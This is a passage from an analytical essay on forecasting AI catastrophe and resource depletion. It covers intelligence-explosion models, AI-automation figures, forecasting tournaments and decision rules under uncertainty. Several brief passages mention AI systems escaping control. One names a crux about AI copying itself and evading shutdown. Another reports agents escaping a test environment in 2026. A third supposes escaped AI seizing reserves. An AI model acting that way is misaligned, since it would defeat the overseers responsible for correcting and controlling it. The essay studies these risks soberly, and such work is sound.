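His last objection, that the quantity in the equations may not be intelligence at all, is harder to answer. Ord makes the related point that models of efficiency describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not its quality. Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that had grown exponentially, and said that nobody had done so. METR's time horizon now partly meets that challenge. But it mainly covers software and research tasks, and more than half of its growth came from extra computing power, which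 an explosion on fixed hardware would not have.

Thorstad also argues persuasively that earlier arguments for an intelligence explosion are weak. Chalmers supported the claim that smarter designers build proportionately smarter machines by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. As Thorstad says, one case from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries remained, cannot show that returns would hold up through many rounds of improvement. Bostrom assumed that chips had improved under roughly constant research effort, but that effort had grown enormously. Tadepalli's calculation avoids both mistakes by measuring the growth of research effort and dividing by it.

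#### The argument that nobody has seen one

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, argues from the record instead. He writes that in the sixty years since Good's paper, no AI system had achieved sustained self-improvement. In experiments, modest gains had levelled off after a round or two, and people had devised every major new design. He concludes that this long absence should make everyone more sceptical.

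He was right that nobody had observed an explosion, and nobody has since. But most of those sixty years did not test whether one could happen, because AI systems could not yet do AI research. The experiments that levelled off are better evidence, though they tested weaker systems than today's.

El Louadi also reports that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so gains must shrink as systems approach that limit. The figures are therefore weak evidence that research was becoming less productive.

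### Who measures AI's share of AI research

His manuscript, dated November 2025, also came before AI companies published their latest figures on automation. These are among the newest measurements.

| Measurement | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI research that AI completes with only high-level supervision | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic |
| Running time of coding agents at OpenAI | 3.1 workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | OpenAI |
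| Length of task that AI completes half the time | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | METR |
| Computing power needed for a fixed score on difficult science questions | Falling about 3.2-fold a year | Outside researchers |

Anthropic sorted its research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli could not use the results to calibrate his model because Anthropic published only the totals, not the tasks or their ratings. OpenAI's figure measures how long agents run, but an agent can run all day without producing anything useful. Li and colleagues point out that the figure measures neither the amount of effective research nor r. OpenAI also reports that it had more computing power than before and that people still had to steer the work.

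Both companies have reasons to look advanced to investors and some reason to look cautious to regulators, so the direction of any bias is unclear. Outsiders may also learn less in future. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom expected companies or governments to increasingly keep their most capable coding and research systems for internal use. Twenty named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, although interviewees at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers had sought out some of them because they had written about the subject, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

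The outside measurements have their own weaknesses. Researchers inferred the fall in computing power from the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and their 90% range runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. This estimate is the primary evidence for the most important input in Tadepalli's model, and it covers only 19 months. Oil statistics cover more than a century, and importers, exporters and international agencies can check each other's figures.

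AI now has measured trends, though they are much shorter and harder to check than those for oil and metals. The AI and resource forecasts are closer when it comes to the threshold. World3's forecast depends on a combined stock of resources that no agency measures, while Tadepalli's model depends on an efficiency rate that researchers have measured badly but could measure better. Companies could help most by publishing how much computing power their systems need for a fixed set of tasks each year.

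An explosion might also be hard to recognise early. Li and colleagues derive a formula for the number of improvements an ideal observer must see to tell steady from accelerating progress. If each improvement raises software quality by 5% and the observer accepts a 5% chance of error, the formula gives roughly 45 improvements. By then the software would be about nine times as good. Real observers would need longer because they see published papers and new products, often months late.

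### From an explosion to a catastrophe

None of these models gives the probability of a catastrophe. Tadepalli's simulations address only whether AI progress would accelerate on its own, and an intelligence explosion under human control could be the kind of success Good hoped for. Even if the chance of an explosion were 49%, proving that one was certain would only about double the estimated risk of a catastrophe from an explosion, whereas estimates of how likely an explosion is to end in catastrophe can differ far more than twofold. AI could also cause a catastrophe without an explosion.

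Ord gives several reasons why an explosion would be dangerous. Research on AI capabilities might speed up more than research on safety or public debate. An AI system with bad aims could corrupt every system it helped to build. Larger jumps between models would leave people fewer chances to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones. Nobody has measured how strong these mechanisms are, and forecasters have nothing in nature to check them against, as collider physicists had with cosmic rays.

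Li and colleagues sketch a possible model of this link as a race between AI capability and human oversight, in which a fixed share of research effort goes to oversight. Whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends almost entirely on how the returns to the two kinds of research compare. The share affects the long-run result only if those returns are exactly balanced. A company that raised oversight's share from 10% to 30% might gain time, but oversight would still fall behind if capability research had the higher returns. Researchers can estimate the returns to capability research from benchmark scores, prices and staff numbers, but they have no agreed measure of progress in oversight from which to calculate its returns.

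## Whether forecasters show skill on catastrophic risks

The models in the last section rely on human judgement for the step from an intelligence explosion to a catastrophe, as World3 does for the deaths that might follow a collapse. If some people judge such steps better than others, their estimates deserve more weight. The largest attempt to find out whether some do is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group Philip Tetlock helps run, held from June to October 2022.

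The tournament had 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in Tetlock's earlier tournaments on questions that resolved within a year or two, such as who would win a foreign election or what gold would cost. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate.

### The tournament of 2022

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

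1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed their answers with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which debated again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise a last time.

Participants also wrote their reasons, and the organisers paid prizes to those whose explanations their teammates found most useful. The organisers set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 to reward accuracy on questions that had resolved by then.

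The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, probably nothing in recorded history meets even the first definition, since by its figures the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of humanity, but over decades.

These are the median probabilities for the period up to 2100, most of them from a post that Hadshar wrote with FRI. The expert figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from specialists in those fields.

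| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% | 6% |

Experts put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 12%, and of one from any cause at 20%. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

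The tournament did not ask about a catastrophe caused by resource depletion. The superforecasters' median forecasts for all causes together were 9% for a catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and their medians for depletion alone could not have been higher if each forecaster was coherent. Both limits are above their figures for AI, so the results do not show whether they would have ranked depletion or AI as the greater danger.

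#### Why few people changed their minds

The organisers had hoped that debate would bring the groups' forecasts closer together. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. That roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger called persuasion "largely a wash" and thought the news in those months might explain some of the change. A commenter on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters.

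Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say the stalemate would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions so distant that they would never be embarrassed by the outcome. As evidence, the researchers report that people who were very worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. That evidence concerns only the worried participants, although the sceptics had just as little to fear from being wrong about 2100.

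Peter McCluskey, one of the more worried superforecasters, blamed the format. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he says that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. He also says that superforecasters who thought recent progress in AI was hype did not look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

Selection also affected both groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about extinction from AI is common. Karger recalls three superforecasters who refused to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. So the medians may not represent experts or superforecasters in general.

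#### Where the groups agreed

The two groups gave nearly identical answers for asteroids and other natural dangers. Astral Codex Ten found similar agreement on questions about global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Where there was a clear record, both groups used it in much the same way. They disagreed about nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Their agreement on the other questions makes it unlikely that either group was careless with numbers in general, but it does not show which was better at judging events without a record.

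How a question is asked can affect the answer more than who answers it. FRI asked several hundred members of the public for the same probabilities, and their medians were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then showed the same people the odds of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median for AI fell 600,000-fold, to 1 in 30 million, and the median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, though the respondents had been given no new information about AI.

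Known odds can improve an estimate. During the interview, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. Karger told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, and she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But known odds can also anchor people's answers. When the researchers cut the lowest odds from the list they gave the public, several people simply chose the lowest that remained. By the time of the interview, FRI had not tried this on superforecasters or experts, who are more used to probabilities and might change their answers less.

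### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-range questions, because nobody can reward a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100 and good short-term substitutes for these questions are hard to find. They recommended reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for accurately predicting other forecasters' answers.

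A forecaster can be rewarded for predicting a group's median answer, which she cannot see. In a simple version of the rule, she earns more the smaller the squared difference between her prediction and the median, so her best answer is the median she expects. If she thinks the group will work hard and find the best available estimate, she has to look for that estimate too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to settle on.

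Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers would soon be known. As Karger describes it, they divided 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups. One group had no incentive, one earned money for accuracy about the events, and one earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group without one.

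Scoring forecasters on how well they predict a group's answers works only as well as the group chosen. In Karger's example, someone asked to predict how a random person in New York would answer a hard question might say 50%, whatever she believed herself. A group of good forecasters creates the same problem if its members share a bias. Suppose the best estimate of some risk is 5%, but everyone in the group says 1%. A forecaster who has worked out the 5% and knows the group well gets the best score by answering 1%. She is rewarded for knowing about the bias, and no one could detect it from the scores.

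The 2021 experiment could not test for this on long-range questions because its superforecasters were answering the kind of questions they were known to be good at. Nobody has shown that they are good at estimating the chance of extinction.

Tournament participants gave their own forecasts and then predicted the medians of the superforecasters and the experts. They could earn money only for the predicted medians. FRI's main results use participants' own forecasts, so participants had no reason to copy the consensus, but they also weren't paid for accuracy on the long-run probabilities in the table.

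People who were better at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth gave a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, against 3% for all AI experts. Among superforecasters, the top fifth gave 0.088%, against 0.38% for the whole group. But the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting one another; they were no better than experts at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts together. Familiarity with that community could explain both the high scores and the low estimates, so the scores are weak evidence that the low estimates are right.

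### The first questions to resolve

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. Four of the questions were about AI's scores on tests, and on all four AI did better than most forecasters had expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

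| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

How far the four results should shift trust towards the experts depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four reflect the same general progress in language models. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1, so someone who had trusted both groups equally would move to about 72% for the experts. The true ratio is probably closer to 2.5 to 1. Either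 ratio reflects who foresaw the progress of AI, which is the first link in the chain, and is little evidence of what would follow from that progress.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, but were more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast. General optimism about technology explains this pattern at least as well as superior knowledge of AI does.

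Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

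FRI then checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of the various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the short-run results give no good basis for choosing between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%.

A correlation near zero does not prove that short-run skill is irrelevant. Karger predicted in 2024 that the result would be unclear, because the participants most and least worried about AI had made very similar short-run forecasts. Similar forecasts receive similar accuracy scores, so the resolved questions could have revealed only a large difference in skill between the two groups.

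#### Questions that resolve in 2030

The next batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

On a separate question about when AI would have a long list of advanced capabilities, the experts answered 2046 and the superforecasters 2060. The 2030 results should also let FRI check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of long-run risk. With the first results, FRI announced a panel of experts who would forecast AI progress repeatedly.

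### What success on slow-moving series can show

The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Their success is good evidence for using trend extrapolation to forecast something like next year's oil output, as long as the process behind the series stays the same. But it gives no reason to think extrapolation can predict a break in the trend, because the no-change rule forecasts no change even in the year before a collapse.

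Scoring rules hardly penalise this blind spot. Suppose a trend has a 2% chance of breaking each year. One forecaster always says 0%, and another correctly says 2%. Their average Brier scores will be almost the same, at 0.0200 and 0.0196. Over thirty years there is a 55% chance that the trend never breaks, in which case the first forecaster will have a perfect record and the second a slightly worse one. Narayanan and Kapoor showed that scores are no better at detecting overestimates of rare events.

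A long record of good forecasts of copper output or AI test scores therefore shows skill only at the measured link.

Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose subjects that seldom change, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time for border changes.

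Expertise can therefore help over decades, even with rare events, and a forecaster's short-range advantage may give some indication of how well it will last. But several countries had built nuclear weapons before 1988, so the specialists had past cases to study. They also had a known mechanism, since a weapons programme takes years and leaves signs that a specialist can recognise. Forecasters of extinction from AI, or of a worldwide collapse through depletion, have no past cases, and the mechanism is disputed.

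### The adversarial collaboration

The tournament may have ended in stalemate because participants had too many questions and too little time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people and AI as the only topic. Its summary of the project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes two groups of eleven. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group were all experts, suggested by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by other effective altruists.

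The participants read, wrote and argued for eight weeks, partly on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Over the project, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the project, the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap.

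The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds. In a good crux, people think the answer that would change their minds is reasonably likely. One of the best was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. If it did, the sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold, to about 1%. But they gave that finding only about a 1% chance, so they did not expect to change their estimate much. If there were no such finding by 2030, the concerned group would worry less, because years of progress would have passed without the danger appearing.

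On average, the participants' answers implied that resolving this question would narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. In the Hugging Face incident of 2026, AI agents escaped a test environment, which is related to what the question describes. But the escape alone does not show that they could sustain themselves afterwards and resist shutdown.

The two groups' remaining cruxes had little in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know how research on aligning AI would go and whether major powers would go to war. The sceptics wanted to see whether new lethal technologies appeared and whether AI systems would visibly seek power. Both groups expected to learn little from the economic effects of AI in the next few years, but a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

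Most of the disagreement was about the longer run. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

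These dates reflected a dispute over reference classes. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the large animals that died out after humans arrived. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted demonstrations. More forecasting questions would not settle which starting point is right unless the world begins to change quickly while people can still observe it.

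The participants disagreed much less about what to do. In surveys at the start and end of the 2022 tournament, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers' time. Superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only in the closing survey, when they had to divide $50 billion as if the world were spending nothing on any of the risks. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

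## How to act when the two kinds of estimate cannot be reconciled

A government can respond to a danger without knowing whether its probability is 1% or 25%, as long as it would do the same in both cases. Deciding what to do is harder when it has to choose between that danger and another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a depletion crisis has a 3% to 6% chance of happening this century and would destroy 100 units of whatever the government wants to protect, while an AI catastrophe has a 0.1% to 20% chance and would destroy 1,000 units. Informed people's estimates fall throughout both ranges.

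The expected loss is 3 to 6 units from depletion and 1 to 200 from AI. AI is the larger risk if the probability of an AI catastrophe is above 0.6%, and depletion is the larger risk if that probability is below 0.3%. Between those two figures, which risk is larger depends on the estimate for depletion.

Suppose also that the government can afford only one of two programmes, each costing half a unit. A minerals programme would cut the probability of a depletion crisis by a fifth, and an AI programme would do the same for an AI catastrophe. On average, the minerals programme would save 0.6 to 1.2 units, so it is worth its cost on any estimate. The AI programme would save 0.2 to 40 units.

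### A single best guess

The simplest rule is to choose one probability for each danger and fund the programme with the larger expected saving. The midpoint of the AI range is about 10%, which gives an expected loss of 100 units, compared with 4.5 for depletion, so the AI programme is the clear choice under this rule.

But there are other ways to find the middle of such a wide range. One is to use 1.4%, which is 14 times the bottom of the range and a fourteenth of the top, and gives an expected loss of 14 units. Someone who thinks each doubling within the range is equally likely to contain the true figure should use the resulting average, 3.8%, which gives 38 units. AI comes first on all three figures, but depletion comes first if the government's adviser says 0.1%. The rule always gives an answer, but that answer depends on who supplies the guess. Shrinkage would adjust the guess by an amount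 that depends on a prior nobody has measured.

### Planning for the worst case

Under the strictest form of precaution, the government ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This doesn't help here, because both disasters remain possible whichever programme it funds. The worst outcome is always a loss of 1,100 units plus whatever the government has spent, so by this rule it should spend nothing.

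The rule has more effect when an action can make a disaster impossible. If a worldwide ban on advanced AI could rule out an AI catastrophe, the worst remaining outcome would be a depletion crisis with a loss of 100 units. The government would then accept a ban that caused any loss below 1,000 units, even if the chance of an AI catastrophe were one in a billion. But an opponent could imagine a worse outcome that might follow from the ban, such as a plague that AI would have helped to cure, and the same rule would then forbid the ban.

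Governments have mostly endorsed a weaker version of the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that where serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Under this principle, a government should not insist on proof before acting on either danger. But whether a measure is cost-effective depends partly on how likely the damage is, so the government still needs to estimate that probability.

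### A set of credences

Someone whose evidence does not support a single probability can use a set of probabilities instead, an approach that philosophers and statisticians call imprecise probability. For AI, the set would contain every probability from 0.1% to 20%. Under one common rule, she rejects an option only if another is better under every probability in the set. She would reject spending nothing, because the minerals programme is always better, but she could not reject either programme in favour of the other.

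A more cautious person might judge each option by the credences in the set that are least favourable to it. Which option she then prefers depends on what she is cautious about.

- If she looks at total losses, the least favourable credences are 6% for depletion and 20% for AI. The expected loss, including the money spent, is 206 units if she does nothing, 205.3 with the minerals programme and 166.5 with the AI programme. She chooses the AI programme.
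- If she looks at what her money achieves, the minerals programme gains at least 0.1 units after its cost, while the AI programme might lose 0.3. She chooses minerals.

Two people with the same credences can therefore disagree because one mainly fears disaster and the other mainly fears wasting money. The result also depends on the limits of the set: if the lowest credible figure for AI were 0.4% instead of 0.1%, the AI programme would gain at least 0.3 units and come first on both tests. Whoever decides which experts count as credible may therefore, in effect, be choosing the programme.

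New evidence can settle which risk ranks first without producing agreement on the probability. Suppose researchers find something ten times more likely to turn up if an AI catastrophe is coming than if it is not. The range of estimates then moves from 0.1–20% to about 1–71%. The estimates are now further apart in percentage points, but even the lowest gives an expected loss of 10 units, compared with 6 for depletion. Evidence that multiplied the odds of an AI catastrophe by about six would be enough to put AI first for everyone, while evidence would have to divide those odds by about 83 to put depletion first for everyone.

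### Robust decision-making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision-making for problems where people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. Analysts test a few proposed policies in many scenarios and look for the conditions under which each policy fails. They then change the policy or add another and test again. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most scenarios, even if it is not the best in any. RAND and the US Bureau of Reclamation used the method to study future water shortages in the Colorado River basin.

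In the example, the minerals programme does little if AI is dangerous, and the AI programme loses money if it isn't. An analyst might therefore propose a third option, reserves of food and backup power, which would also cost half a unit and would cut the loss from either disaster by 15%. The table shows each option's expected saving, net of cost.

| Probability of depletion crisis and AI catastrophe | Minerals | AI | Reserves |
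|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0.1% | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.10 |
| 6% and 0.1% | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3% and 20% | 0.10 | 39.50 | 29.95 |
| 6% and 20% | 0.70 | 39.50 | 30.40 |

Which option is robust depends on what "acceptable" means. The reserves never lose money, and they capture about three-quarters of the gain from the AI programme when AI is dangerous. They are acceptable if the standard is never losing money, and so is the minerals programme. Only the AI programme is acceptable if the standard is always coming within one unit of the best option.

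The case for reserves also assumes that they would help in an AI catastrophe. If AI systems that had escaped human control could seize or disable the reserves, they would save nothing in such a catastrophe, and the minerals programme would do better in every row. An analyst can add that scenario to the list, but she still has to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include. If she then favours the policy that succeeds in most of them, she is treating them all as equally likely.

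### Break-even analysis

One can also turn the question round and ask how much a programme would have to achieve to be worth its cost. If it costs c and the catastrophe would cost L, it is worth funding when

reduction in probability > c/L

To be worth the money, the AI programme has to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe by 0.5/1,000, or 0.05 percentage points. That is 1/400 of the probability for someone who puts it at 20%, but half of it for someone who puts it at 0.1%, so a programme that cuts the probability by a fifth is not worth the money to the second person. The minerals programme has to lower the probability of a depletion crisis by 0.5 percentage points, which is a sixth of the lowest estimate and a twelfth of the highest.

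The method is most useful for finding out when a disagreement about probability matters. Requiring AI companies to report accidents might cost 0.01 units. That is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, a hundredth of even the sceptic's 0.1%. A ban costing 50 units has to lower the chance by 5 percentage points, which is impossible in the view of anyone who puts the chance below 5%. Believers and sceptics can therefore often agree on cheap measures but not on expensive ones.

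Someone still has to estimate the reduction, which may be as hard as estimating the probability. And if several measures pass the test but there is money for only one, the government has to compare the dangers after all.

### Big bang, low bar

The break-even formula implies that a larger possible loss justifies acting on a smaller probability. The philosopher Huw Price thinks people overlook this so often that it needs a slogan, and he offers the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2024) as one.

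In a 2023 editorial, *Nature*'s editors told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harm AI was already doing. Price objected that they had dismissed the danger without the expertise, or the near certainty, that dismissing a danger of that size would require. He did not claim to know how large the danger was.

His main comparison is with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that the forecast cold made launching too dangerous. Thiokol's managers recommended a delay, but NASA officials objected angrily and the managers gave way. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who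 served on the official inquiry, found that NASA engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

The shuttles flew 135 missions, two of which ended in disaster. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per launch, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. The engineers' estimate was much closer, but they had better evidence than anyone has about an AI catastrophe. Thiokol's staff had designed the seals and found damaged ones after earlier flights. Price accepts that the experts were easier to identify in the Challenger case. He argues that the difference in evidence is one of degree, because NASA had no large trials either, and people who manage risks often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities.

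Price uses airlines as a rough guide to acceptable risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is around one serious accident per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk from AI that might threaten the species. The lowest figure in the example, 0.1%, is 10,000 times higher. An expert could be 99% sure that AI is harmless and still arrive at 0.1%, if she thinks the chance of catastrophe is 10% if she is wrong.

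The airline figure is a loose guide, because it applies to one flight out of tens of millions each year, while the 0.1% applies to a whole century. Price's argument is a good reason to take both dangers seriously, but not to fund one before the other. If the limit rises as the possible loss falls, it would be one in a million for a depletion crisis, and 3% is far above that as well.

Price also argues that the burden of proof should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. In an example he takes from the philosopher Heather Douglas, emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing a real one is so harmful, while courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to set AI risk aside need a much stronger case than people who want to examine it. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning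 to the harm of restricting people's freedom and put the burden on those who want restrictions. A government could accept both arguments by requiring much stronger evidence to ban AI than to investigate it.

#### Pascal's mugging

If a large enough loss can justify acting on any probability, however small, people can get their way by describing larger and larger losses. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) recounts a version in which a man who says he is a wizard offers Pascal a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The man is almost certainly lying, but he promises so much that the expected gain still exceeds the value of the wallet. In the budget example, somebody could claim that a third danger has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a loss of a trillion units. Its expected loss would be 1,000 units, five times the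 highest figure for AI.

Price answers that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the alarm, so a warning from a leading AI researcher deserves more attention than one from a stranger. He adds that the objection has little to do with AI, because the probabilities people claim for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny.

Cremer and Kemp think this second answer avoids the problem. It assumes that the claimed probabilities can be trusted, and it gives no guidance on dangers that really are very unlikely. Price's answer seems right for the example, since people sensibly insure against events with a 0.1% chance, but it would fail if the true range for AI extended down to one in a billion. His evidence that the claimed probabilities are high is also weak, because the survey he cites asked people who already worked on long-term AI risk.

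Cremer and Kemp suggest a minimum probability or a test of plausibility, so that researchers do not spend time on fictional events. But a government that ignores every danger below 1% will ignore ten unrelated dangers of 0.5% each, although there is about a 5% chance that at least one of them will happen. A plausibility test avoids this problem because it excludes only events that have no believable way of coming about. The wizard fails this test, while an AI catastrophe and a collapse through depletion both have mechanisms that people can examine and dispute.

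### What matters besides the size of a risk

Even if two dangers had the same expected loss, it could make sense to deal with one first, for example because preparing for it would take longer than the warning allows. Suppose replacing a scarce mineral takes ten years and the shortage would be visible fifteen years ahead. The government can wait five years after the shortage becomes visible before it starts. If preparing for an AI emergency takes two years and the warning would come six months ahead, the government has to start before there is any warning.

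However, a gradual danger does not always leave more time to act. In a 2005 report for the US Department of Energy, Robert Hirsch and two colleagues concluded that, to avoid a shortage, a crash programme to replace oil would have to begin 20 years before world output peaked. Since nobody can identify a peak until it has passed, the only safe course would be to start early, as with an abrupt event.

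A government can correct some mistakes later, so it matters whether a step is reversible. Some aquifers recover when farmers pump less, but nobody can recall an AI model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a reason to postpone irreversible steps, including precautions that are hard to undo, while researchers learn more. Cremer and Kemp warn that governments which take emergency powers in a crisis often keep them. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the severity of the disaster. This correlation does not prove that the powers caused deaths, but it undermines the assumption that drastic measures are the safe choice.

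The same money can achieve more on a neglected problem. Mining companies already search for new deposits for profit, so a government that adds to their efforts may achieve little. If the minerals programme cut the probability of a depletion crisis by a hundredth instead of a fifth, it would save at most 0.06 units and would not be worth its cost. By the same argument, spending on water and fisheries should achieve more than spending on metals, because the market does less to protect them. But people may also neglect a problem because they don't know how to solve it, and then extra money would achieve little too.

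The value of further research depends on what the government might do with the results. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is either 0.1% or 20%, with an even chance of each, and a study could reveal which. If the only options are the minerals programme and the AI programme, the study is worth about 0.35 units, because without it the government would choose the AI programme and lose very little if the probability turned out to be 0.1%. If the choice is instead whether to impose a ban that costs 50 units and removes the whole risk, the study is worth 24.5 units, because it could prevent an unnecessary ban. Research on the probability of catastrophe therefore matters most before expensive and restrictive decisions, and only if the results arrive before the event.

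When a danger is gradual and its warning signs are reliable, officials can watch prices and well levels and revise their plans every year. But such signs can be falsely reassuring, as cod catches off Newfoundland were. With AI, accidents in testing provide some warning, but a sudden jump in capability might leave no time between the first serious accident and the catastrophe.

### Studying vulnerability instead of events

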